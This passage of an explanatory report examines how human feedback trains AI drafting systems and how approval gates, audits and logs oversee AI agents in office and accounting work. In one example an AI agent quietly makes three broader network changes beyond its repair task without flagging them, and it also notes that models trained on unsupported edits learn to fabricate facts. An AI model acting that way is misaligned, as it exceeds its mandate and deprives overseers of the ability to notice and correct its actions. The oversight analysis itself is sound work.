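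Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't wait for the result. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 30,000 of 300,000 denials were wrong, and 20% of the wrongly denied patients appealed, a much higher rate than among other patients. Even if all those appeals succeeded, 24,000 wrong denials would stand. The insurer would need to audit a sample of all its denials to learn how many were wrong.

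## Reviewers rank and criticise text written by language models, from 2022

An insurer's denial is either justified or not, but the letter explaining it can be written in many acceptable ways. Language models now draft such letters, along with customer replies and case notes, and reviewers rarely have one correct version to compare a draft with. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they built software that takes notes to summarise Airbnb's support cases, described in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*.

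Reviewers of text written by language models choose the better of two drafts, edit a draft, or comment on what is wrong with it. Choosing between drafts produces a preference pair, which is two drafts for the same case and a record of which one the reviewer judged better. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such comparisons to train language models to follow instructions, and developers have since adapted the approach to office work.

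### From a choice to a score

The usual formula for preferences comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that each draft has a hidden score, *r*, and that the chance of a reviewer preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 2 and B scores 1, and 95% if A scores 4 and B scores 1.

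Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate them from reviewers' choices. The training penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the reviewer's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the reviewer chose A and 1.31 when the reviewer chose B. The developers then train the language model to write drafts that score highly, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers could skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

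*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a reviewer prefers one text to another, but not how strongly. If every reviewer finds draft A slightly clearer than draft B, the formula scores A far above B, just as it would if B contained a serious mistake.

### Raising one draft and lowering the other

The simplest way to use a preference pair is to train the model on the preferred reply and discard the other. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found that training a small model only on the preferred replies in a public dataset also made it more likely to produce the rejected ones. The two replies to a question usually resemble each other, and ordinary training does not penalise the rejected one.

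Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds such a penalty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. ORPO summarises a whole draft by *P*, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long draft doesn't score badly just for being long. The odds of a draft are P ÷ (1 − P), and the odds ratio, *OR*, is the odds of the preferred draft divided by the odds of the rejected one. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is then

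loss = −ln P(preferred) − λ × ln(OR ÷ (1 + OR))

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the preferred draft. The second term shrinks as the preferred draft becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used λ values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models.

Suppose a customer asks about a refund. Draft A gives the deadline for cancelling, draft B is friendly but omits the deadline, and the reviewer prefers A. At first the model is more likely to write B than A. The table shows the loss for this initial model and after two possible changes to it, with λ = 0.1.

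| | P(A) | P(B) | Odds ratio | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.693 | 0.092 | 0.785 |
| Both drafts become more likely | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.511 | 0.094 | 0.605 |
| A becomes more likely, B less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.511 | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The first term is the same in the last two rows, so ordinary training would treat the two changes as equally good. Only the second term favours the change that makes the vague reply less likely.

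### Learning from plain approvals and rejections

Most offices have few preference pairs but many approvals and rejections of single drafts. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only the approvals and rejections. For each draft, the method measures how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began, and compares this with an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. Training pushes approved drafts above that baseline and rejected drafts below it.

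In tests on general conversation, this method worked as well as direct preference optimization or better, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one model, it still did better than direct preference optimization after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. They recommend that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. By this rule, if reviewers approve 9,700 drafts and reject 300, each rejection should count as much as about 22 to 32 approvals. The rule corrects for the imbalance between approvals and rejections, but not for careless approvals.

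The method also limits the harm from wrong labels, because an approved draft that keeps becoming less likely during training soon has almost no influence. However, this can discard a correct label that is hard to learn.

### What an edit contains

An edit, like a corrected account code, shows what the reviewer wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) sets out three ways to use edits. Developers can train on the edited text as an example of a good answer, treat the original and edited versions as a preference pair, or measure how much the reviewer changed and try to reduce it.

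All three can go wrong if the reviewer used information the model wasn't given. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 patient visits in the United States. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the material given to the model. For example, a doctor might correctly add a recent test result, but a model trained to produce that addition without seeing the result learns to make up test results. A claims handler who adds "as we agreed by phone" to a letter creates the same risk.

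The researchers couldn't release the real edits, so they had a language model simulate edits to summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. Training on all the edits increased unsupported content. When they removed unsupported and purely stylistic edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records. Real edits are probably messier than simulated ones, so a company may find them harder to filter.

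Wu and colleagues filter edits at Airbnb in a similar way. A language model, with human checks on a sample, compares each note before and after the worker's edit, and only clear improvements become preference pairs. On 1,200 cases, training on these edits raised the completeness of the notes slightly, from 0.824 to 0.842. Their truthfulness was already close to the maximum before this training and stayed almost unchanged, at 0.996.

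### Airbnb's support workers

Airbnb also uses workers' feedback to improve drafted replies. Customer support isn't strictly back-office work, because the reviewers are serving customers as they check the drafts, but an insurer's letters about claims could go through the same process. In the system that Zhao and colleagues describe, software searches about 10,000 documents, including help pages, policies and past cases. It passes the most relevant to a language model, which drafts a reply. The worker sees two drafts in random order and gives four kinds of feedback:

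- which draft is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better;
- whether the worker will use the draft, and why, in their own words;
- whether the documents behind it were relevant;
- which documents or facts were missing.

The first two kinds of feedback train the model that writes the replies, and the other two train the search. This separation is useful because a model that writes well can still produce a poor reply if the search returns the wrong policy.

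In the pilot, 40 workers in a messaging channel gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per worker per day. Before that, Airbnb collected feedback separately from live work, partly in spreadsheets, and needed three months to update its models. The new process cut the update time to weeks. The table compares the original system with versions trained on the two kinds of feedback.

| | Original | Separate feedback | Live feedback |
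|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of relevant documents in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Citation accuracy is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. Even the best figure is low, but the measure also counts a suitable document against the model if the person didn't cite it. When people compared replies directly, they preferred the new system's 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Workers also used 4.5% more of the drafts.

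The comparison between the last two columns is less convincing than the overall improvement, because the test cases were the final tenth of the live feedback and so favoured a system trained on the other nine-tenths. The gains in writing depended on the model. In a repeat with other models, live feedback raised helpfulness from 0.379 to 0.606 for a model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. A company starting with one of today's much stronger models would probably gain more from feedback about missing documents than from feedback about writing.

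### Preferred drafts and adopted drafts

Zhao and colleagues also tested which of the workers' choices to learn from. One version learned from every pair in which a worker had called a draft better or significantly better. Another learned only from the pairs in which the worker had also adopted the draft.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
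| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted drafts only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. Keeping only the adopted drafts raised citation accuracy above its original level but removed two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. This is probably because a worker can prefer a draft for its tone or clarity without checking its sources, but is responsible for a reply that goes to a customer.

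The third row may not be the best choice for everyone. A wrong citation in a letter about an insurance claim could mislead the customer about their rights, but a support worker who only wants a readable starting point might reasonably prefer the second version.

### When to ask, and which answers to keep

Feedback takes time that a worker in a live chat may not have, so Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb compared feedback given during a case with feedback given afterwards, in about 2,000 cases. They measured quality by how often checkers found the feedback consistent with the conversation and the worker's reply. For example, feedback preferring draft A would be inconsistent if the worker sent draft B. Delay made almost no difference to the first three kinds of feedback. For missing documents, consistency was 76.5% when workers answered at once and 63.9% when they answered later, presumably because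 they had forgotten what they had looked up. The researchers recommend asking about missing documents immediately and leaving the other questions until the worker has replied to the customer.

The median time for each of the four steps was between one and two minutes. At that speed, 11 cases a day take about an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that workers who gave feedback were still as productive as those who gave none, but warn that people may tire of the task over a longer period.

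Some of the feedback was poor, so the researchers used a language model to remove examples in which the draft had ignored its instructions or the worker's feedback conflicted with the worker's own actions. It removed 14.3% of the examples for training the search and 34.5% of those for training the writer. With the filter, recall rose from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation accuracy from 0.112 to 0.131, while the other scores hardly changed. Without it, live feedback produced the same recall and citation accuracy as the old separate feedback. Much of live feedback's apparent advantage on those two measures may therefore come from discarding bad examples.

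### NVIDIA's internal assistant

NVIDIA relied on anyone who chose to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, whereas Airbnb asked a small group of workers for detailed feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's internal assistant, which answers questions about topics such as holidays, benefits and company policy. More than 30,000 employees can use it, and about 800 did so each week, asking some 2,000 questions.

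In three months the assistant received 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. If each rating was for a different question, people rated about one answer in 20. The assistant first routes a question to one of seven specialised components, then rewords it, searches for documents and writes an answer. Any of these steps can fail, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one did.

The developers could trace some faults because the system logged the chosen component, the reworded question and the search results for every answer. One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada had, and the router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. Routing errors like this accounted for 26 of the 495 complaints. In another case, the system expanded "RESS" to "Resource" when it stood for Real Estate and Site Services. From a review of 250 complaints,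 the researchers estimated that rewording errors accounted for about 16 of the 495. They classed the remaining 91.5% as "other".

They then trained smaller models for the two steps they had diagnosed:

| Step | Old model (70 billion parameters) | New model (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 96% right, 0.26 seconds | 96% right, 0.08 seconds |
| Rewording | 73.8% right, 1.9 seconds | 77.5% right, 1.1 seconds |

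The smaller router is much cheaper to run, and before training it was right only 14% of the time. But the figures are weak evidence that employees got better answers. The routing data consisted of 32 corrected decisions and 729 others, apparently those behind answers people had liked. If so, the test mostly measured agreement with the old router. A language model generated the 5,000 rewording examples from four real mistakes. Shukla and colleagues don't report whether complaints fell afterwards.

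Automatic checking was also less reliable than the paper suggests. A language model flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, and people confirmed only 32 of them. By these figures, 77% of the flags were false alarms, although the paper gives 77% as the rate at which the checker detected errors. The checker still saved work, since people had to examine 140 decisions instead of all of them.

### Corrections as written rules

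A company can also improve its software without retraining, by saving corrections and supplying them with later cases. Airbnb's note-taking system reuses corrections within a single case. When a worker corrects a note, the system adds the corrected version to the model's instructions, so later notes build on it.

Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe Google Cloud software that makes corrections to invoice processing permanent. Suppose an expert explains that bills for new boilers belong under building improvements, not repairs. The software handles this in four steps:

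1. A language model turns the explanation into a rule with exact conditions, such as the vendor and the wording of the bill.
2. A program checks that the rule applies to the invoice in question.
3. The program tries the rule on a sample of other invoices. If it would change any that it shouldn't, the language model narrows the conditions, up to three times.
4. The expert approves or rejects the rule.

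An approved rule corrects the invoice software's output, and the original output stays on record. This could solve the boiler problem from the earlier example, in which clerks missed most of the wrong codes and retraining reinforced the mistake. An expert who notices the mistake can correct all later boiler bills with one rule, and the company can withdraw that rule just as quickly. But a mistaken rule would also miscode later bills just as quickly. Google has published working code for this system but no results from an office that uses it.

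Many AI agents now have a memory for such lessons. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) lists Claude Managed Agents and Microsoft Copilot Studio among the products that offer one. But an agent can store a correction and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TellOnce* with 19 programming tasks based on one person's past corrections. The table gives the average share of that person's preferences that six models followed.

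| What the AI agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved from a memory | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with a check on whether it followed them | 70.1% |

Checking the work against the rules made a large difference, but choosing the relevant rules made little. The test covers only one person's habits, and programming differs from office correspondence. Still, a company that adds "always state the appeal deadline" to its instructions should also check that its letters state it.

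*Decision Context* (2026) reports that indirect signals from an AI agent's work didn't help until the system extracted an explicit lesson from them. This is a reason to ask reviewers for a short comment when they reject a draft.

### Manuals that software helps to revise

Rules can also go into a manual that people read. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested this with eight engineers at Amazon Web Services who kept an online reporting service running. Such teams follow runbooks, which are step-by-step manuals for diagnosing and fixing faults. For eight weeks, an AI agent read the runbook and posted advice on each new fault report. For another nine weeks, it also compared its advice with how the engineers had solved each problem, then suggested additions to the runbook. An engineer had to review every change.

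The study's results don't establish that the suggestions helped. Engineers made 28 changes to the runbook in the first phase, when there were 77 reports. In the second phase, after the AI agent began suggesting changes, they made 21, when there were 155 reports, so the number of changes per report fell by more than half. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm rose from 4.2 days to 4.7. Neither comparison shows that the suggestions did harm, because the engineers were busier in the second phase and one fault could set off several alarms. The engineers said the system helped them work faster and wanted to keep it.

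Human review prevented at least one error, when the AI agent suggested checking a log file that didn't exist. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an AI agent read its own past feedback, because one wrong suggestion can then lead to others. The same can happen if a reviewer approves a runbook entry without noticing a mistake in it, since the AI agent will consult that entry the next time.

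### Conflicting corrections and old rules

Reviewers don't always want the same thing. Suppose 60% of them prefer replies that state the refund amount and 40% prefer replies that leave it out. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the two kinds of reply scores 0.41 apart, as if the reviewers shared one mild preference. But if the 40% all handle disputed refunds, where stating an amount could commit the company to paying it, the model needs to learn two rules, one for disputed refunds and one for the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization can leave the minority's choice more likely than the majority's if the original model was sufficiently more likely to produce it.

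Written rules make such conflicts easier to find. Zhou and colleagues' system compares each new correction with the existing rules and revises, replaces or adds to them. It records where each rule applies, so that an instruction for one project isn't applied to all the others. Google's software checks whether a new rule overlaps with an old one. Neither system can determine which of two supervisors is right about refund amounts, so a company has to give someone the authority to decide.

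Rules also go out of date. If the company changes its refund deadline, deleting one rule is much easier than relabelling two years of training data, but somebody has to remember that the rule exists. Over the 17 weeks of the Amazon study, the runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000, and the AI agent couldn't remove obsolete advice. Google's software doesn't yet track how well each rule performs or retire old ones. Its developers propose flagging rules that haven't applied to any case for some time. That would help remove unused rules, but outdated rules that still apply every day do more harm, and the company would find them only by checking the results.

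### Adoption as a measure of convenience

Workers adopt drafts partly to save time, so adoption is a weaker test of a draft than it appears from Airbnb's results. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are correct. Careful workers adopt 95% of the correct drafts and 60% of the wrong ones, so they send 915, of which 6.6% are wrong. When the office gets busy, they adopt 98% of the correct drafts and 90% of the wrong ones, so they send 972, of which 9.3% are wrong. The adoption rate has risen from 91.5% to 97.2% without any change in the model, and the adopted drafts have become worse training data.

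Saving workers time may not benefit customers. Wu and colleagues found that their note-taking software reduced the time workers spent on each case by 3%, while customers' ratings stayed about the same. As with invoices, a company needs an audit sample to find out whether the drafts its workers adopt are correct.

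## AI agents act and people approve, 2025 and 2026

When AI drafts a reply, a support worker still has to send it. An AI agent can send the reply itself, and in the accounts department it can change a vendor's bank details, post an entry and schedule a payment in a single run. The reviewer approves these actions just before they happen, and may be the last person able to stop them.

An AI agent might handle each invoice in six steps: it finds the vendor, matches the bill to an order, codes it, looks for duplicates, updates the vendor's details and schedules the payment. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all six right on 0.99⁶, or about 94%, of invoices, the same accuracy as in the running example. But a reviewer who sees only the proposed payment can easily miss an early error, because the later steps are consistent with it. For example, if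 the agent picked the wrong vendor, the payment will show that vendor's correct bank details.

Approving each step separately would expose more of these errors, but six approvals at 45 seconds each take four and a half minutes, while a clerk can process the whole invoice by hand in two minutes. A company therefore has to choose where to put its approval gates, the points where the process stops until a person approves, rejects or asks for changes.

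### An approval gate in Apache Airflow

Apache Airflow is free software that companies use to run scheduled data jobs, such as a weekly sales report. Its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a human review gate that developers can turn on for output written by an AI agent. A review is always in one of six states.

| State | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pending review | The AI agent has produced an output | The job waits for the reviewer |
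| Changes requested | The reviewer has sent comments | The AI agent writes a new output, which goes back to pending |
| Approved | The reviewer has accepted the output | The job passes the output on |
| Rejected | The reviewer has refused the output | The job fails |
| Maximum iterations exceeded | The reviewer has asked for changes to the last permitted output | The job fails |
| Timeout exceeded | Time has run out without a final decision | The job fails |

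By default, a reviewer can see up to five outputs, must approve or reject the fifth, and has no time limit. If the developers set a limit, it covers all the rounds together, including the time the AI agent spends rewriting. Silence never counts as approval. That is the right default for a payment, although a payment that fails over a weekend may miss an early-payment discount.

If the developers have set Airflow to retry failed jobs, a rejection makes it run the model again for a new first output and restart the review. The gate covers only the AI agent's final output, so if the agent uses a tool that posts an entry or sends an email, this happens before the reviewer sees anything. A retry will then repeat the action, unless the developers have turned on a feature that replays the earlier results. A company that wants people to approve payments should therefore put the payment after the gate,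 and not give the agent a tool that makes payments.

Airflow stores the AI agent's instructions, every output, every comment and the reviewer's action. In recent versions, the replay feature also stores a digest, which is a short code computed from the output that the reviewer commented on. If a retry produces different text, the digest no longer matches and the reviewer has to look again.

Two gaps would matter to an auditor. First, reviewers can also respond from a general list of pending actions, which has an approve button but doesn't display the output. Second, the documented record of each response contains the action, the comment and the round, but not the reviewer's name or the model version, so an auditor would have to find those in other logs.

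### Uber's invoices

In an engineering blog post, Uber describes a human review step in its accounts payable department. Suppliers send invoices in more than 25 languages, and each invoice has 15 to 20 fields plus line items. A language model extracts the values, and a second program applies Uber's business rules. A reviewer then sees the original document next to the extracted values, with warnings about anything doubtful. Once the reviewer approves the invoice, it goes to the main accounting system for further approval and then payment.

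The new process cut average handling time by 70% and halved manual invoicing. Costs fell only 25% to 30%, perhaps because handling is only part of the cost and the software adds its own. Overall accuracy was 90%, and 35% of invoices were almost perfect, so reviewers still had plenty to correct. These results come from GPT-4, and today's models should do considerably better.

Uber plans to remove the reviewer where the software has always been right. *Learning from Accountants* likewise predicts that the share of invoices needing much human attention will shrink. But a short perfect record is weak evidence of accuracy. Software with a true error rate of 14% on a supplier's invoices would still have about a 5% chance of reading 20 in a row correctly (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). Ruling out an error rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300 correct invoices in a row.

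A long record doesn't protect against change either. In an example from COSO, a vendor's new contract template contained unfamiliar wording, which the software misread as "no discount". The company responded by flagging new templates automatically, and Uber could do the same for suppliers it no longer reviews.

### Approval rates and review hours

Uber's post doesn't report how often reviewers approved an invoice unchanged. The largest set of measurements, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mostly concerns programming. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming tool, which asks them to approve each action unless they turn these requests off. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned the requests off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%.

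Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the tool starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic also had its model classify nearly a million actions by other companies' software. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Only 0.8% of all the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

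None of these numbers measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. They are also a poor guide to accounting work, because programmers can run code to see if it works, and Anthropic expects people to hand over control more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

In *RecSys Factory*, Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) describe a platform they built at the Chinese internet company Tencent, where AI agents help run recommendation systems. They give a rare estimate of workload, reporting that keeping these systems running takes 40 to 80 hours of human review a month for each line of business. For comparison, reviewing the 3,000 low-scoring invoices in the running example takes 37.5 hours. Their pilot of the approval gate had only 16 runs by two test accounts, too few to yield an approval rate. In one run, the tester never answered the request.

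### The case for approving every consequential action

Ao and colleagues also make the strongest defence of approval gates. When a job on their platform fails, an AI agent reads the logs and sends an engineer or manager a card with its diagnosis, its proposed changes to the settings and the number of attempts so far. The person can approve the changes, reject them or supply different settings. If the model's confidence is below 0.4, the card has no working approve button, and the person has to write the fix.

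Ao and colleagues considered asking a person only when confidence is low, but rejected the idea because every fix changes shared systems and the company must be able to trace an incident to whoever approved the change. They also report diagnoses that made sense on their own but broke business rules the AI agent had no access to. Some human decisions depended on unwritten facts, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze.

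The better argument for human review is that reviewers may know facts the model doesn't have. In an accounts department, for example, the reviewer may know that the company is in dispute with a plumber and has agreed to withhold payment. The model's confidence score can't reflect a fact it doesn't have, so referring only low-confidence cases to a person gives no protection against this kind of error.

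The argument from tracing is weaker. A name on an approval shows who clicked, but not whether they checked anything, and Green's objection that officials can shift the blame onto such a person applies here. A company could also hold someone responsible for setting the AI agent's limits, without asking anyone to approve each action. Tencent's own platform shows the approval card only when a training job has failed, and successful jobs continue without approval.

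### The case for approving only exceptions

Banks and insurers often let an AI agent complete routine cases and send unusual ones to a person. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs a company that sells software for such decisions, explains the approach in Mills (2026), *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*. For an insurance claim, an AI agent might extract the facts from documents and compare them with the customer's cover. The insurer then applies fixed rules to determine which claims go through. It starts with a narrow group of simple claims and widens it as the AI agent proves accurate.

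COSO describes a similar arrangement for matching accounting entries. The AI agent posts an entry only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to decide. The main argument for this approach is cost, as in the earlier example where only low-scoring invoices were referred.

Limits on single actions may not prevent losses that build up over many actions. If an AI agent can make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, 500 wrong payments of $900 each would cost $450,000 without any being flagged for review. The company also needs a limit on total payments for each vendor and each day.

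Some errors never reach a review queue. In one of COSO's examples, software recorded expected costs each month based on a supplier's past invoices. When the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the software stopped recording the monthly cost. An approval step would not have caught the error, because there was no entry to approve. Accountants found the gap when they compared the month's totals with what they expected.

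### The case for letting the system act and checking afterwards

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor the system and intervene. Anthropic sells AI agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but reviewers do tend to check a reliable machine less over time.

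Markus Nispel, a technology executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks, makes the same case with two examples in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. In one, an AI agent repairs a network fault at two in the morning, within set limits, and a person checks the result later that morning. In the other, an agent fixes the fault but also makes three broader changes. Nobody notices them because the agent's limits didn't require it to flag them and the log records only part of what it did. Nispel recommends that AI agents start by only making suggestions and get wider powers as they prove reliable.

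Checking afterwards works for actions that the company can undo. An accountant can reclassify the cost of a boiler from repairs to building improvements at any time before the accounts close, and often later, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster. The company also can't rely on checking afterwards where the law requires a person to decide, as with many medical denials.

Under the referral rule, whether a person should review an action depends heavily on how much an error would cost. Suppose an AI agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and a $1.50 review catches half of the errors. If a wrong ledger account costs $40 to fix, a review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $40, or $0.40, which is less than the review costs. If a wrong change to a vendor's bank details costs $5,000, a review prevents an average loss of $50. The company should then have a person approve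 every change of bank details, even if each approval takes a half-hour phone call, and audit only a sample of the ledger entries. Much of the disagreement among the three camps disappears once they specify which action they mean.

### "Humanwashing"

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". They think companies use it to make a product look safe without saying what the person does, much as other companies use green slogans.

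Wilson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "loop". Someone who steers a robot from a distance is part of a control loop. The robot's sensors send the operator information, the operator sends back instructions, and the robot changes what it does. A colleague who promises to keep you in the loop offers only information and doesn't expect you to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems lack the return path of a control loop, so describing a person as "in the loop" implies control where there may be none. They accept that machine learning has a real loop when people's feedback improves the next version, but point out that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

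A complaint made with the thumbs-down button on NVIDIA's assistant may improve later answers, but the employee has already received the wrong number of vacation days. A clerk's correction can both stop an error and train the model, but each effect needs separate evidence. For example, retraining on 100,000 corrections a year doesn't show how many errors a company's clerks let through.

PredictAP already retrains its invoice models daily on customers' corrections, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they say that systems which learn from people in this way are nowhere near use in consequential settings. At Airflow's gate, a reviewer who requests changes alters the output before the job passes it on. This is equivalent to the robot operator's return path, so Wilson and colleagues also go too far in seeing no such equivalent in decision systems.

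Their practical advice still holds despite both objections. Anyone told that a human is in the loop should ask whether that person is training the system or deciding the case, what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is for that effect. An approval gate lets the reviewer stop an action, but only known-answer cases or an audit sample can show whether the reviewer stops the actions that should be stopped.

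### What makes a review auditable

An auditor may examine an approval a year after the reviewer gave it. For the boiler bill, a useful record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The bill, the order, the proposed account "repairs", and a warning about the unusually large sum | Whether the reviewer could have spotted the error |
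| Decision and reason | A named clerk changed the account to "building improvements" because the bill is for a new boiler | Whether the change was deliberate and followed the rules |
| Versions | Model 7, instructions 12, threshold 92.5% | Which other invoices may have the same error |
| Follow-up | A supervisor recoded six earlier boiler bills, and a test a month later found no new errors | Whether anyone fixed the cause |

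For high-impact uses, COSO recommends logging the prompts, outputs, model version, settings and any added tools. Recording the version matters because a vendor can change its software without the customer noticing. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find certain clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update made the text recognition worse. The team found the problem in a quarterly check and went back to the old version within 24 hours.

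COSO also wants companies to control who can change the AI's settings. Otherwise, the manager of an overdue queue could shrink it by lowering the confidence threshold, without anyone reviewing the cases. COSO therefore separates configuring the AI from reviewing its output. More than one person must approve a change to the posting threshold, and a sample of new entries is then checked.

To show that exceptions are followed up, COSO suggests tracking how long they stay open and keeping a log of each problem, its cause, the correction and a later test. The later test matters because staff can close an exception without fixing the problem. COSO adds that records should be in proportion to the risk, since too much paperwork would use up the time the AI saves.

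*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a fuller record for difficult questions, such as how much a bank should set aside for bad loans. The accountant first writes down an independent estimate. The model then gives its answer with links to its sources. The accountant checks the evidence and reasoning, then records a conclusion with reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. This would let an auditor see the accountant's initial estimate, which an ordinary approval log lacks.

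Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the origins of 18 figures. The search ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. A reviewer given a link to the right page still has to check that the figure comes from the right row, year and unit of a table on it.

Huang and colleagues haven't tested whether accountants reach better conclusions with their method. They warn that checks can become a formality, that a wrong first estimate can be hard to abandon, and that a process with perfect records can still produce poor judgments.

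### Management reviews under US audit standards

Auditors had to decide how far to trust a manager's approval long before AI agents. They call a manager's check of figures or of other people's work a management review control. CAQ's *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020), a study from the Center for Audit Quality, an American auditing group, describes such reviews as critical to reliable financial reporting. They are also hard to audit well. The PCAOB's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) uses an audit firm's insufficient testing of them as its worked example of a deficient audit. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of American listed companies.)

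The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the main standard for auditing a company's internal controls. Under it, accurate accounts don't prove that the controls work, because a serious weakness can exist even if it hasn't led to a serious error. A company therefore can't defend a careless approval process by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

The standard also distinguishes company-wide controls by how precise they are. If one is precise enough to catch a significant error on its own, the auditor does not need to test other controls for the same risk. Others only show that a lower-level control may have failed. For example, a manager might review total repair spending each month and investigate any difference of more than $20,000 from the budget. If the software wrongly counts 40 new boilers at $5,000 each as repairs over the year, the error totals $200,000 but averages only about $16,700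 a month, so the manager can review carefully every month and still miss it.

An auditor may use tests that a company's own staff ran only if those staff are both competent and objective. High competence doesn't make up for low objectivity, or the reverse. An auditor should therefore hesitate to use an accuracy test run by a team whose bonuses depend on automating more invoices.

COSO's advice on AI isn't law, but it matters because AS 2201 directs auditors to judge controls by the same framework management uses, which at many companies is COSO's. COSO recommends human checking in proportion to the risk, but doesn't require a person to approve every entry. It treats an AI output as a claim that needs evidence. The methods it lists include having a person redo all or part of the work, tests on known cases, continuous monitoring, outside certification and comparison between models.

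### A second model as checker

Comparing two models works the same way as comparing two clerks did in the census offices, and it costs far less. Suppose a second model codes all 10,000 invoices without seeing the first model's answers, and also gets 600 wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 36 invoices. The company can catch most of the errors by sending every disagreement to a person.

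Two language models probably share many mistakes, since they are trained on similar text and may misapply the same house rule. Suppose each model miscodes 600 invoices, including 300 on which both give the same wrong code. They will disagree on 600 invoices, 300 that only the first model got wrong and 300 that only the second got wrong. Reviewing this short queue is a good use of a person's time, because the first model's code is wrong on half of it. The 300 shared errors go through because the models agree. A fixed rule, such as "any bill for a new boiler above $2,000 is an improvement", may catch errors that a second model repeats.

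Review is dependent when the checker sees the first system's work, and language models doing this kind of review show a weakness that resembles automation bias. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to judge whether code had a security flaw, using 916 pairs of flawed and repaired versions of the same code. An analysis program supplied notes about the safety checks in the code, and the researchers made some of the notes false. A false assurance stated that a missing check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing.

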